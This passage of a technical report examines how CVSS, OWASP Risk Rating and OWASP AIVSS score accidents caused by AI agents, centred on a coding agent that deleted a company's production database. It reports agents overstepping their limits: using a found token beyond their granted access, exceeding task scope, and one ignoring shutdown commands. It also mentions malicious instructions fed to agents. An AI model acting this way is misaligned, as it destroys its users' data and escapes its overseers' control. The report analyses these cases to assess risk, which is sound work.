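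Automation wouldn't necessarily catch this. FIRST recommends taking the requirements from an asset database that lists each server's importance and internet exposure. For the PocketOS agent, such a database would have returned the values for staging. A safer method is to find every credential the agent could read and use the requirements of the most important system any of them can access. That takes much more work, and it would have succeeded at PocketOS only if someone had known what the token could do, which Crane did not.

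Under FIRST's rules, any system that stores unencrypted login credentials, including those embedded in scripts or source code, should have a High Confidentiality Requirement. The token was probably such a credential. But the deletion disclosed nothing, and a requirement has no effect when the matching loss is None, so the High rating would have appeared in the vector without changing the score.

### Supplemental metrics

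Version 4.0 has six optional supplemental metrics, which do not change the CVSS score. The vendor or another scorer can supply the values, and the customer decides what to do with them.

| Metric | What it records | Fit with accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Whether the consequences reach the IEC 61508 injury threshold | Good, for physical harm |
| Automatable | Whether attackers can automate an attack across many targets | Poor |
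| Recovery | Whether services recover automatically, need the user's help or are beyond the user's power to restore | Good |
| Value Density | Whether the attacker gains control of few resources (Diffuse) or many (Concentrated) | Fair, if the agent's reach stands in for the attacker's gain |
| Vulnerability Response Effort | How hard it is for customers to make the quickest available response | Good for the fix, but not for the damage |
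| Provider Urgency | The vendor's own rating, from Clear to Red | Fair, but without fixed criteria |

Recovery is the most useful supplemental metric for accidents because it distinguishes minor incidents from disasters. If Railway's 48-hour delay had been in place, Crane could have restored the volume himself, and the value would have been User. Without the delay he couldn't, which suggests Irrecoverable. Irrecoverable would still be correct after Railway restored the data, because FIRST defines Recovery by what the user can do.

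The Recovery metric covers services, though, and an accident may destroy data while the service keeps running. Once PocketOS was running on its three-month-old copy, an analyst could have argued for a Recovery value of User because manual work had restored the service. A company scoring accidents should apply Recovery to data as well and record this as an internal rule.

Value Density comes close to measuring blast radius. FIRST lists databases and cloud providers as examples of concentrated value, while a personal phone or email account is usually diffuse. In the PocketOS accident, nobody gained control of anything, but the agent had a token for the whole cloud account, so Concentrated is the natural choice.

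Response Effort covers the response to the vulnerability, not the clean-up, so the day Crane spent rebuilding bookings doesn't count. Revoking the PocketOS token would have been Low effort, since FIRST counts simple configuration changes as Low.

The Automatable metric records whether an attacker can reliably automate four steps: finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw. An agent that makes the same mistake at a thousand companies may do widespread damage, but it doesn't go through those steps. The correct value would therefore be No, which could wrongly suggest that the problem will stay small.

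FIRST lets customers give these metrics as much weight as they like in their own decisions. For example, a company could sensibly choose to investigate every accident marked both Irrecoverable and Concentrated before looking at any scores, but the published score would not reflect that choice.

### A precedent from medical devices

When CVSS version 3.1 came out, SecurityWeek reported that specialists in healthcare and industrial systems had complained about misleading scores for years. Their attempts to add physical safety to CVSS are the closest precedents for adding accidents caused by AI agents.

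Coley and Chase kept the metrics and formula of CVSS 3.0 and added questions that help an analyst choose the values. The analyst considers six kinds of data or functions, including those for diagnosis, therapy and clinical workflow, and the worst answer determines each impact metric. Some answers are flagged for a possible effect on patient safety, which means a separate hazard analysis may be necessary. The analyst can record all the answers in an extended vector, whose codes begin with X, alongside the ordinary CVSS vector.

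The attacker stayed in. The impact questions ask what an attacker can read, alter or block, and the exploitability metrics keep their usual meanings.

The rubric's treatment of the security requirements would transfer well to agents. An analyst chooses High if a loss would be catastrophic in any of several respects, including delayed therapy, wrong therapy, reputation, finances and daily operations, so financial or reputational harm can raise the score. A version for agents could include stranded customers or unwanted purchases, although the cap in version 3.1 would still limit their effect.

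Coley and Chase also wanted to record the number of patients affected but couldn't fit it in. Members of their working group regretted that CVSS version 3.0 had dropped Collateral Damage Potential, a metric that covered loss of life, physical assets, productivity and revenue. That metric would have described the harm from the agent that ordered 500 chairs much better than a limited loss of integrity does.

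FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification Decision* describes trials of the rubric with four manufacturers, whose teams rescored six known vulnerabilities in their own products. Three stayed in the same severity band and two dropped a band. The sixth rose from 5.3 to 8.0 because the rubric's questions led the team to consequences it had missed. The teams thought the new scores were more accurate in every case. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small and the teams were judging their own scores. They support using structured questions to find overlooked losses, an approach that could also help with accidents.

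### A precedent from robots

Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018) went further and changed the CVSS formula in *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities*. They complained, among other things, that a flaw in a car accessory that could let an attacker crash the car scored only 7.6 in CVSS 3.0, or 8.8 with a changed Scope.

Their Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS) adds a Safety metric, H, to the impact side:

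ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A) + 1.2 × H

H is 0.35 if the flaw could hurt people, 0.15 if it could harm only the surroundings, and 0 if it poses no hazard. With an unchanged Scope, a danger to people adds 6.42 × 1.2 × 0.35 = 2.70 points. It adds all of these points regardless of how severe the other losses are, unless the total reaches 10, whereas in CVSS each additional loss adds less than it would alone.

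RVSS also has an Age metric, which multiplies exploitability by up to 1.5 for flaws reported more than three years ago. It divides Attack Vector more finely too, for instance by whether a robot is in a public or restricted place. These changes can raise or lower a score. The score for a missing authorisation check in a small educational robot fell from 9.1 to 7.7, mainly because an attacker would have to get close to the robot.

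RVSS also scores how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw, which gives an awkward result for one of the four test cases. That case is simply a malfunction, in which robot communication software never quits after launching on certain processors. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues score it 0 in CVSS and 5.9 in RVSS. (The CVSS vector printed with it would score 8.1, so the 0 should be treated with some caution.) Safety contributes 2.70 points of the 5.9 and exploitability 3.12, so more than half of the score for a program that fails to quit comes from how easily an attacker could reach it.

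### What an extension for agents could change

RVSS would not qualify as an extension under the framework FIRST introduced with CVSS 3.1, because it changes existing constants and formulas and adds new metrics to existing groups.

Within FIRST's rules, a CVSS extension for agents could add a metric group that records how often the agent causes the harm on benign instructions, how long the owner has to undo it, and which systems the agent's credentials give access to. FIRST allows new metrics to change the score or to be reported alongside it. Its working group doesn't approve extensions, but it gives advice and keeps a public list of those it has validated. Each entry requires a name, a description and an authoritative web page.

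The extension could not remove the exploitability metrics or redefine "attacker" or "user" to include the agent. The CVSS 4.0 glossary defines both as human, so reading the PocketOS deletion with the agent in either role already departs from FIRST's definitions.

If an extension multiplied the CVSS score, an accident that a strict analyst had scored at 0.0 would stay at 0.0 however often it happened. An extension that added points, as the Safety metric does in RVSS, would avoid this.

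FIRST requires the new score to stay between 0 and 10 but doesn't limit the size of the adjustment, so an extension could be designed to cancel out the exploitability metrics. In version 3.1 this would be fairly simple when Scope is unchanged, because exploitability is a separate term that could be subtracted. Version 4.0 has no such term because its lookup table assigns scores to whole combinations of metrics. The designers of an extension would first have to work out how much of each score came from the assumed attacker.

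## The OWASP Risk Rating Methodology

According to the risk-management software company SimpleRisk, OWASP co-founder Jeff Williams created the OWASP Risk Rating Methodology to rate vulnerabilities in web applications. The method assumes an attack throughout, although OWASP's later entry on excessive agency covers accidents. A company that uses the method can change or remove the questions about an attacker, whereas a CVSS extension must still include one.

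### How the rating works

OWASP starts from the formula risk = likelihood × impact. The analyst scores eight factors for likelihood and eight for impact, each from 0 to 9.

| Group | Factor | Options and scores |
|---|---|---|
| Threat agent | Skill level | No technical skills 1, some 3, advanced computer user 5, network and programming skills 6, security penetration skills 9 |
| Threat agent | Motive | Low or no reward 1, possible reward 4, high reward 9 |
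| Threat agent | Opportunity | Needs full access or expensive resources 0, special access 4, some access 7, no access 9 |
| Threat agent | Size | Only developers or administrators 2, people on the internal network 4, partner organisations 5, anyone with a login 6, anyone on the internet 9 |
| Vulnerability | Ease of discovery | Practically impossible 1, difficult 3, easy 7, automated tools available 9 |
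| Vulnerability | Ease of exploit | Theoretical 1, difficult 3, easy 5, automated tools available 9 |
| Vulnerability | Awareness | Unknown 1, hidden 4, obvious 6, public knowledge 9 |
| Vulnerability | Intrusion detection | Active detection 1, logged and reviewed 3, logged without review 8, not logged 9 |
| Technical impact | Loss of confidentiality | Little non-sensitive data 2, little critical or much non-sensitive data 6, much critical data 7, all data 9 |
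| Technical impact | Loss of integrity | Little data slightly corrupt 1, little seriously corrupt 3, much slightly corrupt 5, much seriously corrupt 7, all totally corrupt 9 |
| Technical impact | Loss of availability | Few secondary services 1, few primary or many secondary services 5, many primary services 7, all services 9 |
| Technical impact | Loss of accountability | Actions fully traceable to a person 1, possibly traceable 7, anonymous 9 |
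| Business impact | Financial damage | Less than the cost of the fix 1, minor effect on annual profit 3, significant effect 7, bankruptcy 9 |
| Business impact | Reputation damage | Minimal 1, loss of major accounts 4, loss of goodwill 5, brand damage 9 |
| Business impact | Non-compliance | Minor violation 2, clear violation 5, high-profile violation 7 |
| Business impact | Privacy violation | Disclosure of one person's data 3, hundreds of people's 5, thousands 7, millions 9 |

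The likelihood is the average of the first eight scores. The technical and business factors have separate averages, and OWASP tells analysts to use the business average if they have good information about the business, and the technical one otherwise. An average below 3 is Low, from 3 to just under 6 is Medium, and 6 or more is High. The two bands together determine the rating:

| | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
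|---|---|---|---|
| High impact | Medium | High | Critical |
| Medium impact | Low | Medium | High |
| Low impact | Note | Low | Medium |

In OWASP's worked example, the likelihood is 4.375, the technical impact 7.25 and the business impact 2.25. The flaw would be rated High based on its technical impact, but it is rated Low because its business impact is low. The example includes scores that aren't among the listed options, such as 2 for motive, so analysts evidently don't have to keep to the list.

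Despite the formula, the rating comes from combining the likelihood and impact levels, not from multiplying their scores. *LLM in the Middle*, a review of threats to language-model systems, also calculates the products, and it rates one threat with a product of 33.1 as Medium and another with a product of 24.4 as High. The first threat's likelihood and impact are both near the top of the Medium band, while the second's likelihood just reaches High.

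### The PocketOS deletion, factor by factor

The four vulnerability factors are fairly easy to score for PocketOS. Discovery was easy (7), since the agent went looking for a token and found one in a file it could already read. A 9 seems right for ease of exploit, because a single ordinary API request deleted the volume and the agent is itself an automated tool. Awareness is harder to score. Railway had documented the loss of backups, and another customer had already reported losing a volume, but Crane did not know what his token could do, which suggests "hidden" (4). The closest option for intrusion detection is "logged without review" (8), because nobody looked at the request before Railway carried it out. The average is 7.0, which is High. A stricter analyst might give 5 for ease of exploit, but the average would still be High, at 6.0.

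Skill and motive don't apply to accidents. An analyst could score the model's own skill, but then a very capable model would get a 9, and its capability would make the accident look more likely. Motive would be scored as "low or no reward" (1), which lowers the likelihood, although a lack of motive doesn't make accidents less likely.

Editors have disagreed about how to score the skill factor even for attacks. According to OWASP's *User contributions* (2018), a log of wiki edits, an editor changed the scale in May 2018 so that the least skill scored 9. On the method's discussion page at OWASP (2018), that editor later argued that an exploit simple enough for a baby should get the highest score. Another editor replied that the factor describes the people likely to attack, and that simplicity belongs under ease of exploit. The second reading prevailed. OWASP now refuses further edits on the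 subject and suggests that readers who want a more established method use one such as NIST 800-30. Scoring the factor 9 instead of 1 raises the likelihood score by one point. The rejected reading would have suited accidents better, because causing an accident takes no skill.

The other two threat-agent factors make sense with a new meaning:

- Opportunity can stand for the agent's access. Read literally, the PocketOS deletion needed full access to the account, so it scores 0. But the agent could already open the file containing the token, so under the new meaning it scores 9.
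- Size can stand for the number of people who use the agent. At PocketOS these were developers, so the score is 2 either way.

The intrusion detection factor should also change slightly, to rate how likely someone is to notice a mistake in time rather than detect an attack. Crane was quick to alert Railway publicly, doing so within ten minutes, but the deletion took nine seconds, so the alert came too late to stop it.

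### How a missing attacker changes the rating

OWASP has no option for "no threat agent". The lowest listed scores for the four threat agent factors are 1, 1, 0 and 2. An analyst who skips these questions may still end up with zeros, because some tools start the scores at 0. Beagle Security's *OWASP Risk Rating Calculator* does this for all 16 factors.

The vulnerability factors for PocketOS add up to 28. These are the results of five ways to handle the rest:

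| Threat-agent factors | Calculation | Likelihood | Rating if impact is High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score all four 0 | 28 ÷ 8 | 3.5 (Medium) | High |
| Use the lowest listed options | (28 + 4) ÷ 8 | 4.0 (Medium) | High |
| Reread opportunity and size, score skill and motive 1 | (28 + 11 + 2) ÷ 8 | 5.1 (Medium) | High |
| Reread opportunity and size, leave out skill and motive | (28 + 11) ÷ 6 | 6.5 (High) | Critical |
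| Leave out all four | 28 ÷ 4 | 7.0 (High) | Critical |

Nothing about the accident differs between the rows. If the impact is Medium, the rating moves from Medium to High instead.

Zeros are the worst of these choices. A zero lowers the average as much as strong evidence against an attack would, even though the question just didn't apply. With four zeros, the likelihood can't exceed 4.5 even if every vulnerability factor is 9, so even an accident that happened every day couldn't be rated Critical.

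OWASP itself has left out the threat agent factors before. For its 2017 list of the ten main web application risks, it averaged three likelihood factors (prevalence, detectability and ease of exploit) and multiplied the result by technical impact. OWASP's *Top 10-2017 Note About Risks* (2017) acknowledges that this takes no account of the threat agent or the effect on a particular business. OWASP was rating typical weaknesses across many companies, each with its own attackers, and it warned that the missing factors could change the likelihood significantly. The case for leaving out the threat agent factors is stronger for accidents because there is no attacker to assess.

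### Impact on the business

The method's clearest advantage over CVSS is that its impact factors include financial and reputational damage directly. An agent that orders 500 chairs instead of five can score higher for financial damage than one that orders six.

On the Saturday after the PocketOS deletion, three months of bookings seemed to be permanently lost. Newer customers were still being billed through Stripe but were missing from the restored database, and Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks. A significant effect on annual profit (7) and a loss of goodwill (5) seem fair, though he gave no figures for the cost. Nothing in his account points to a legal violation or a disclosure of personal data, so non-compliance and privacy violation get their lowest listed scores, 2 and 3. The average is 4.25, which is Medium. Once Railway had recovered the data, financial damage might fall to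 3 and the average to 3.25, which is still Medium.

That rating is low for the loss of a company's production database because two of the four business factors hardly apply to deletions. Even if the accident had bankrupted PocketOS and ruined its reputation, the scores would be 9, 9, 2 and 3, which average 5.75, still Medium. OWASP lets analysts estimate the impact from the factors that matter most instead of averaging, which is probably the better approach for deletions.

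The technical factors have a similar problem. The PocketOS incident scores 9 for integrity, 7 for availability, 2 for confidentiality even though nobody saw any data, and 1 for accountability because everyone knew what had sent the command. The average is 4.75, which is Medium, partly because the accountability score lowers it.

Accountability is still a useful factor because CVSS has no separate metric for it. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway's API treated the agent's request as it would a command from a person or an automated script. If PocketOS had relied on Railway's records alone, "possibly traceable" (7) would have been a reasonable score, raising the technical impact to 6.25, or High.

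### An adapted set of likelihood factors

OWASP explicitly allows organisations to choose different factors, rewrite the options and weight some factors more heavily. A company could therefore replace the eight likelihood factors with six that describe accidents. In the set below, access comes from OWASP's opportunity factor, users from size, and time to notice from intrusion detection. The other three are new, and the scores are illustrative.

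| Factor | Options and scores | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A person must grant access first 1, some valuable data within reach 5, the whole account within reach 9 | 9 |
| Users | One team 2, the whole company 6, the public 9 |  2 |
| Target clarity | The user names the exact resource 1, context leaves one candidate 3, several candidates fit 7, no resource named 9 | 9 |
| Shared systems | The action changes one separate object 3, it also affects things that share the object 8 | 8 |
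| Confirmation | A person checks each destructive action 1, people approve by habit 5, no confirmation 9 | 9 |
| Time to notice | Someone reviews actions in time to undo them 1, someone may notice in time 4, logged but too late 8, not logged 9 | 8 |

The total is 45, so the likelihood is 7.5, or High. The 9 for target clarity is the least certain score because Crane didn't publish the exact instruction, but by his account nobody had mentioned a volume.

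Experimental evidence supports the new factors. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 kinds of routine operations work, such as deleting old branches, and varied only the wording of the request. Among runs in which the agents acted at all, they acted on a wrong target in 9.6% when the request named a unique target and in 75.1% when the wording was vaguest. Agents also exceeded the necessary scope more often on the two kinds of shared infrastructure (59.8% and 77.2% of runs) than on tasks that changed one self-contained object (14.4% to 37.6%).

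The agents went ahead in 64.0% of runs where the wording signalled a shared or production system, and in 65.5% of the others. Agents evidently don't become much more careful when the stakes are higher, so a large blast radius should count toward impact and shouldn't lower the likelihood score. Ji and colleagues switched off all confirmations and didn't test the model that PocketOS used, so their percentages are better evidence about which factors matter than about how often a given company will have an accident.

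The evidence on confirmation prompts comes from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested four coding tools on 500 harmless tasks. In one task, a request to tidy up a folder led some agents to delete the only copy of a set of production credentials. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, took out-of-scope actions in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The three more permissive tools did so in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 1.1% in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. The tools differ in other ways, so asking for confirmation may not explain the whole gap.

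Confirmation has a middle option because people stop reading prompts. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of them. Ji and colleagues cite this figure as a sign of the pressure to remove the prompts.

A useful likelihood score should fall when the company fixes something. If PocketOS had required a proper check of each destructive action, the score would have dropped from 7.5 to 6.2, which is still High. Adding Railway's 48-hour delay, and assuming a fair chance that someone notices in time, would lower it to 5.5, or Medium. A company that found Qu and colleagues' results convincing could count confirmation twice, in which case the check alone would lower the score to 5.4.

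Averaging gives access too little weight. If the agent's token had worked only for web domains, the agent couldn't have deleted the production volume unless someone granted it access, yet the likelihood score would have fallen only to 6.2. Access therefore works better as an initial check than as one-sixth of an average, because an agent that can't reach the data can't cause this kind of accident.

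The impact factors need changes too. A company could drop non-compliance and privacy for accidents that disclose nothing, and add blast radius and reversibility from frameworks made for agents. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has three levels of blast radius, from a single user to the whole enterprise or the public, and three of reversibility. *AURA-Eval* (2026) defines reversibility as both whether the data can be recovered and whether anyone can undo the real-world consequences. PocketOS recovered its data, but nobody could undo the disruption at the rental counters that Saturday.

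If ARC's levels are scored 1, 5 and 9, the blast radius scores 9 because the loss reached the public. Before the recovery, reversibility also scores 9, and the four impact factors average 7.5. After it, the deletion counts as partly reversible (5), and the average is 5.5. The rating was therefore Critical on the Saturday and High once the data was back. OWASP advises analysts to assume the worst case, so a company that rated the risk of another such deletion before Railway changed its API should have used Critical.

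### Why customised ratings don't compare

Suppose another company rates the same deletion with OWASP's standard factors and enters zeros for the missing attacker. The likelihood is 3.5 and the business impact on the Saturday is 4.25, so the rating is Medium. This is two bands away from the first company's rating, even though the companies agree on every fact.

Published versions of the method already differ in smaller ways. *Mapping LLM Security Landscapes* (2024) averages technical and business impact, whereas OWASP uses one or the other. Averaging them in OWASP's worked example gives an impact of 4.75 and a rating of Medium instead of Low. *LLM in the Middle* leaves out business impact because it varies between companies.

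OWASP recommends tuning a customised model until its ratings match those of a team of experts. This makes the ratings more useful inside the company, but is likely to widen the differences between companies' ratings because each company has its own experts. A vendor warning its customers about an accident would do better to send them the score for each factor, with the options it used, so they can work out the rating themselves.

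## AIVSS and other scores made for AI

A company that rewrites OWASP's likelihood factors for its own agents gets a rating that means little to anyone else. OWASP also has a shared scoring system for agents, AIVSS. The latest version, 0.8, came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

AIVSS is based on the idea that the same technical flaw does more damage inside an agent. OWASP gives the example of a SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. The flaw might score 8.0 in CVSS in a reporting tool that only displays data. OWASP considers the same flaw catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. The analyst therefore starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and raises it to account for what the agent can do.

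### The ten factors

The uplift depends on ten factors. The analyst scores each one 0 if the agent lacks the characteristic, 0.5 if it has a limited form, and 1 if it has the full form.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in sandboxes or non-critical work | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Some write access, tightly restricted | Broad, powerful access, such as to a cloud account |
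| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for questions and retrieval | Natural language drives planning and tool use |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Limited variation with strict guardrails | High variation with weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
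| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching, such as per tool | Takes on new roles while running |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Works in a complex network of agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools, or write and run code |

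All ten factors describe the agent, so an analyst can score them for an accident without inventing an attacker. Two of them, autonomy and tools, overlap with the confirmation and access factors in the adapted OWASP rating. None of the ten measures how clearly the user named the target or whether anyone can undo the damage.

### The calculation

The uplift is called the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS). The formulas are:

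AARS = (10 − CVSS base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS base + AARS) × mitigation factor, rounded to the nearest tenth

The first bracket is the gap between the CVSS score and the maximum of 10, and the factor sum determines how much of that gap the uplift fills. The two multipliers have three values each:

| Multiplier | Value | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 1.00 | Attackers are exploiting the vulnerability |
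| Threat | 0.97 (default) | Exploit code or a detailed walkthrough exists |
| Threat | 0.50 | No known exploit |
| Mitigation | 1.00 (default) | Mitigations are absent or ineffective |
| Mitigation | 0.83 | Mitigations are incomplete, unreliable or untested |
| Mitigation | 0.67 | Mitigations are tested and consistently enforceable |

OWASP sets the default threat multiplier close to the maximum because attackers can often write an exploit for an agent in ordinary language and can use AI to turn a published description into a working attack. The lowest mitigation factor is 0.67 because OWASP believes no mitigation can remove all the risk that agents add. OWASP calls 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their mitigations work.

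One of OWASP's ten worked examples is an agent that runs a water treatment plant. Malware on a maintenance laptop feeds it false baseline data, and the agent shuts down the city's water supply and starts an automated decontamination. The CVSS base score is 6.9 and the factor sum is 7.5. With the default multipliers, the calculation is:

AARS = (10 − 6.9) × 0.75 × 0.97 = 2.26

AIVSS = (6.9 + 2.26) × 1.0 = 9.16, which rounds to 9.2

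The arithmetic is right, but the CVSS vector behind the 6.9 is odd. It records High impact on the integrity and availability of the vulnerable system and no impact on any subsequent system, although a city has lost its water. OWASP tells analysts to count every system that a compromised agent can reach through its tools. It also gives this agent the full point for multi-agent interaction because the agent coordinates with "downstream physical infrastructure systems", which the vector leaves out.

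An analyst could defend the vector by treating the agent, pumps and dosing equipment as one system, but the score would still not account for harm to the residents. CVSS 4.0 can record predictable injuries through its Safety value, but only in the environmental metrics, and the AIVSS formula starts from the base score. The ten factors can't make up for this because they describe the agent and not the people who depend on it, so the same agent with the same vector would also score 9.2 if it controlled the water at a car wash.

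### Two examples without an attacker

OWASP requires analysts to start with a CVSS 4.0 score, so an analyst scoring an accident has to answer CVSS's questions about an attacker before reaching the ten AIVSS factors. Two of OWASP's worked examples show how it handles this.

In one OWASP example, an agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session because of poor state management, then uses them for privileged actions. The scenario has no attacker, but the vector must include a value for Privileges Required, and OWASP begins its explanation for choosing Low with "The attacker requires Low privileges". OWASP rates all three impacts on the vulnerable system High because of what administrator credentials could do, but describes no actual damage. The base score is 8.7 and the AIVSS score is 9.7.

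The other example is a development flaw that leaves logs missing or wrong, so nobody can reconstruct an incident. Privileges Required is Low again, because a standard user can trigger the actions that fail to log. That user could be innocent, so of the ten examples, this one has the vector closest to describing an accident. But it uses a metric for an attacker's access to describe ordinary use. The base score is 5.3 and the AIVSS score is 8.3.

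OWASP's descriptions of the risks do include accidents. Under tool misuse, it describes an agent that takes "clear cache" as an order to delete the root directory, either because it was manipulated or because it misunderstood. Another entry describes a trading agent that misinterprets a prompt, makes unauthorised high-risk trades and ignores commands to shut down. The references for the same risk include a news report on Google's Antigravity deleting a developer's drive. However, the worked score for tool misuse is for a different scenario, in which an attacker feeds the agent malicious instructions, so an analyst scoring a real "clear cache" accident would have no vector to copy.

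The threat multiplier also concerns attackers. If nobody has published an exploit for an accident, a literal reading gives 0.50, which halves the uplift even if the accident has already happened. Exploit Maturity in CVSS 4.0 has the same problem. Leaving the multiplier at its default of 0.97 avoids this, but OWASP justifies that default by how quickly attackers can use a published flaw.

### Scoring the PocketOS deletion

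An analyst can give PocketOS a base score of 6.9 by treating the agent and the cloud account as one system and copying the exploitability values of Lenovo's deletion flaw. The factors are easier to score, though several are judgement calls. The table below gives one plausible set of factor scores for the setup as Crane understood it that morning, with the agent working in staging, and another for the actual setup.

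| Factor | As Crane understood it | As it was |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tools | 0.5 | 1 |
| Language | 1 | 1 |
| Context | 1 | 1 |
| Non-determinism | 1 | 1 |
| Opacity | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Identity | 0 | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | 1 | 1 |
| Factor sum | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| AIVSS score | 8.7 (High) | 9.2 (Critical) |

The token accounts for the whole difference. It let the agent act alone in production, gave it a powerful cloud tool and let it use authority that nobody had assigned to it. AIVSS therefore reflects a real difference in the agent's reach that a CVSS base score misses. But the difference is only half a point, and an analyst would have had to know about the token to find it. OWASP recommends reassessing a system when its tools or architecture change, but the PocketOS agent acquired its new tool mid-task.

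The final score is also the same as the one for the city's water supply, because both start from 6.9 and have a factor sum of 7.5. Losing a small company's bookings for a weekend was serious for the people involved, but few would consider it as serious as a city losing its water.

AIVSS gives some defences much more weight than others. If PocketOS had required a person to approve every action, the autonomy factor would fall from 1 to 0 but the score only from 9.2 to 8.9, even though approval might have prevented the deletion. The mitigation factor has a much larger effect. The score would be 7.6 if the analyst treated Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions as a partial mitigation, and 6.1 if they treated it as a strong one. The ability to count an undo period is an advantage over CVSS, whose metrics have no clear place for one. But the single judgement of whether a mitigation is partial or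 strong changes the score by 1.5 points, five times as much as the approval step.

### When there is no vulnerability to score

An analyst may conclude that a harm isn't a vulnerability at all, or apply the CVSS rules so strictly that every impact is None. Either way, the natural base score is 0. With nothing to subtract from 10 in the first bracket and the default multipliers, the formula reduces to:

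AIVSS = factor sum × 0.97

For the PocketOS agent, this is 7.5 × 0.97 = 7.275, which rounds to 7.3, or High. A strict reader of CVSS would score the same deletion 0.0. The 7.3 is higher, but it measures only how powerful the agent is, not the harm it caused. The score would be the same if the agent had deleted a temporary file that nobody missed.

AIVSS avoids a score of zero by adding points, but those points don't depend on what the agent damaged. To be useful, they would have to depend on details of the accident, such as how much data was lost or for how long.

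The formula can also give a Medium score to a harm that has become impossible. Suppose PocketOS limited its agent to read-only tools and had a person approve every action. The agent could no longer delete the volume, so the base score for that deletion would be 0. The factor sum would fall to 5.5, but the formula would still return 5.3, or Medium. A sensible analyst would then remove the deletion from the list, but the score would not show that this was justified. If a company used AIVSS to decide when an accident had been dealt with, it would need a separate rule for closing it.

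### Probability without an accident rate

OWASP notes that an agent's behaviour varies from run to run, so a vulnerability may cause harm only some of the time. It says this requires "a shift from 'exploitability' to 'probability' in assessment," which is very close to what scoring accidents requires. But the AIVSS formula keeps exploitability in the CVSS base score, and neither multiplier measures how often anything goes wrong.

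The non-determinism factor comes closest to measuring how often an agent causes harm, but it records only whether the agent's results vary. Two coding agents that both vary widely would each get 1, even if one destroyed important data 200 times as often as the other. An agent that deleted the wrong folder every time would score 0 because it is perfectly predictable, so its accident would rate lower than the same accident in an agent that rarely makes the mistake.

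The non-determinism factor has little effect on the score. With a base score of 6.9, raising the factor from 0 to 1 adds 0.3 points. The scoring system also has no input for an agent's measured accident rate.

### How the scores bunch together

The ten worked examples cover a wide range of CVSS base scores, and AIVSS pushes nearly all of them towards the top of the scale:

| Example | CVSS base | Factor sum | AIVSS |
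|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 (Critical) | 9.5 | 10.0 (Critical) |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 (Critical) | 9.0 | 9.9 (Critical) |
| Supply chain | 9.3 (Critical) | 6.5 | 9.7 (Critical) |
| Access control (retained credentials) | 8.7 (High) | 8.0 | 9.7 (Critical) |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 (High) | 7.5 | 9.3 (Critical) |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 (High) | 8.0 | 9.4 (Critical) |
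| Critical systems (water supply) | 6.9 (Medium) | 7.5 | 9.2 (Critical) |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 (Medium) | 7.5 | 8.9 (High) |
| Untraceability (missing logs) | 5.3 (Medium) | 6.5 | 8.3 (High) |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 (Low) | 6.5 | 7.1 (High) |

Across the ten examples, base scores from 2.1 to 9.4 become AIVSS scores from 7.1 to 10.0. The base scores cover all four bands from Low to Critical, with three examples rated Critical. After the uplift, seven are Critical and three are High.

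Rearranging the formula shows why. Let *k* be the share of the gap that the uplift fills, which is the factor sum divided by ten and multiplied by the threat multiplier. Before any mitigation:

AIVSS = 10 × *k* + (1 − *k*) × CVSS base

The first term depends only on the agent and the threat multiplier, so it sets a minimum score for every harm that agent could do. The second term shrinks the differences between harms. With a factor sum of 7.5 and the default multiplier, *k* is 0.7275, so the minimum is 7.3 and each point of difference in the base score becomes about 0.27. Every harm is then at least High, and those with a base score of 6.2 or more are Critical. If an agent had the full point for every factor, any harm it did would score at least 9.7, or exactly 10.0 once attackers had used the flaw.

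The shrinking happens to make disagreements about the attacker matter less. The three readings of the PocketOS deletion differed by up to 3.1 points in CVSS 3.1, and a gap of that size in the base score would shrink to about 0.8 for this agent. But the formula shrinks real differences between harms by the same proportion. An unwanted change to an unimportant file would have a base score of 5.3 under the vector from the missing-logs example, which records a limited loss of integrity. In the PocketOS agent, the same change would score 8.7, half a point below the loss of the production database.

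Strong mitigations lower the bunched scores without spreading them out. For an agent with a factor sum of 7.5, every possible score then lies between 4.9 and 6.7, so every harm is rated Medium. With strong mitigations, no agent can score above 6.7. This cap conflicts with OWASP's description of the CVSS score as the "baseline risk floor". The tool misuse example has a base score of 9.4 but would score 6.6 with strong mitigations.

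The choice of examples contributes to the problem. All ten have factor sums of at least 6.5 and get the full point for opacity. Scores would vary more for a more limited agent. With a factor sum of 2, for instance, the minimum score would be 1.9 and most of the difference between harms would remain. AIVSS could therefore sort a simple assistant's accidents reasonably well, but it works worst for powerful agents, which tend to be the ones that delete production databases.

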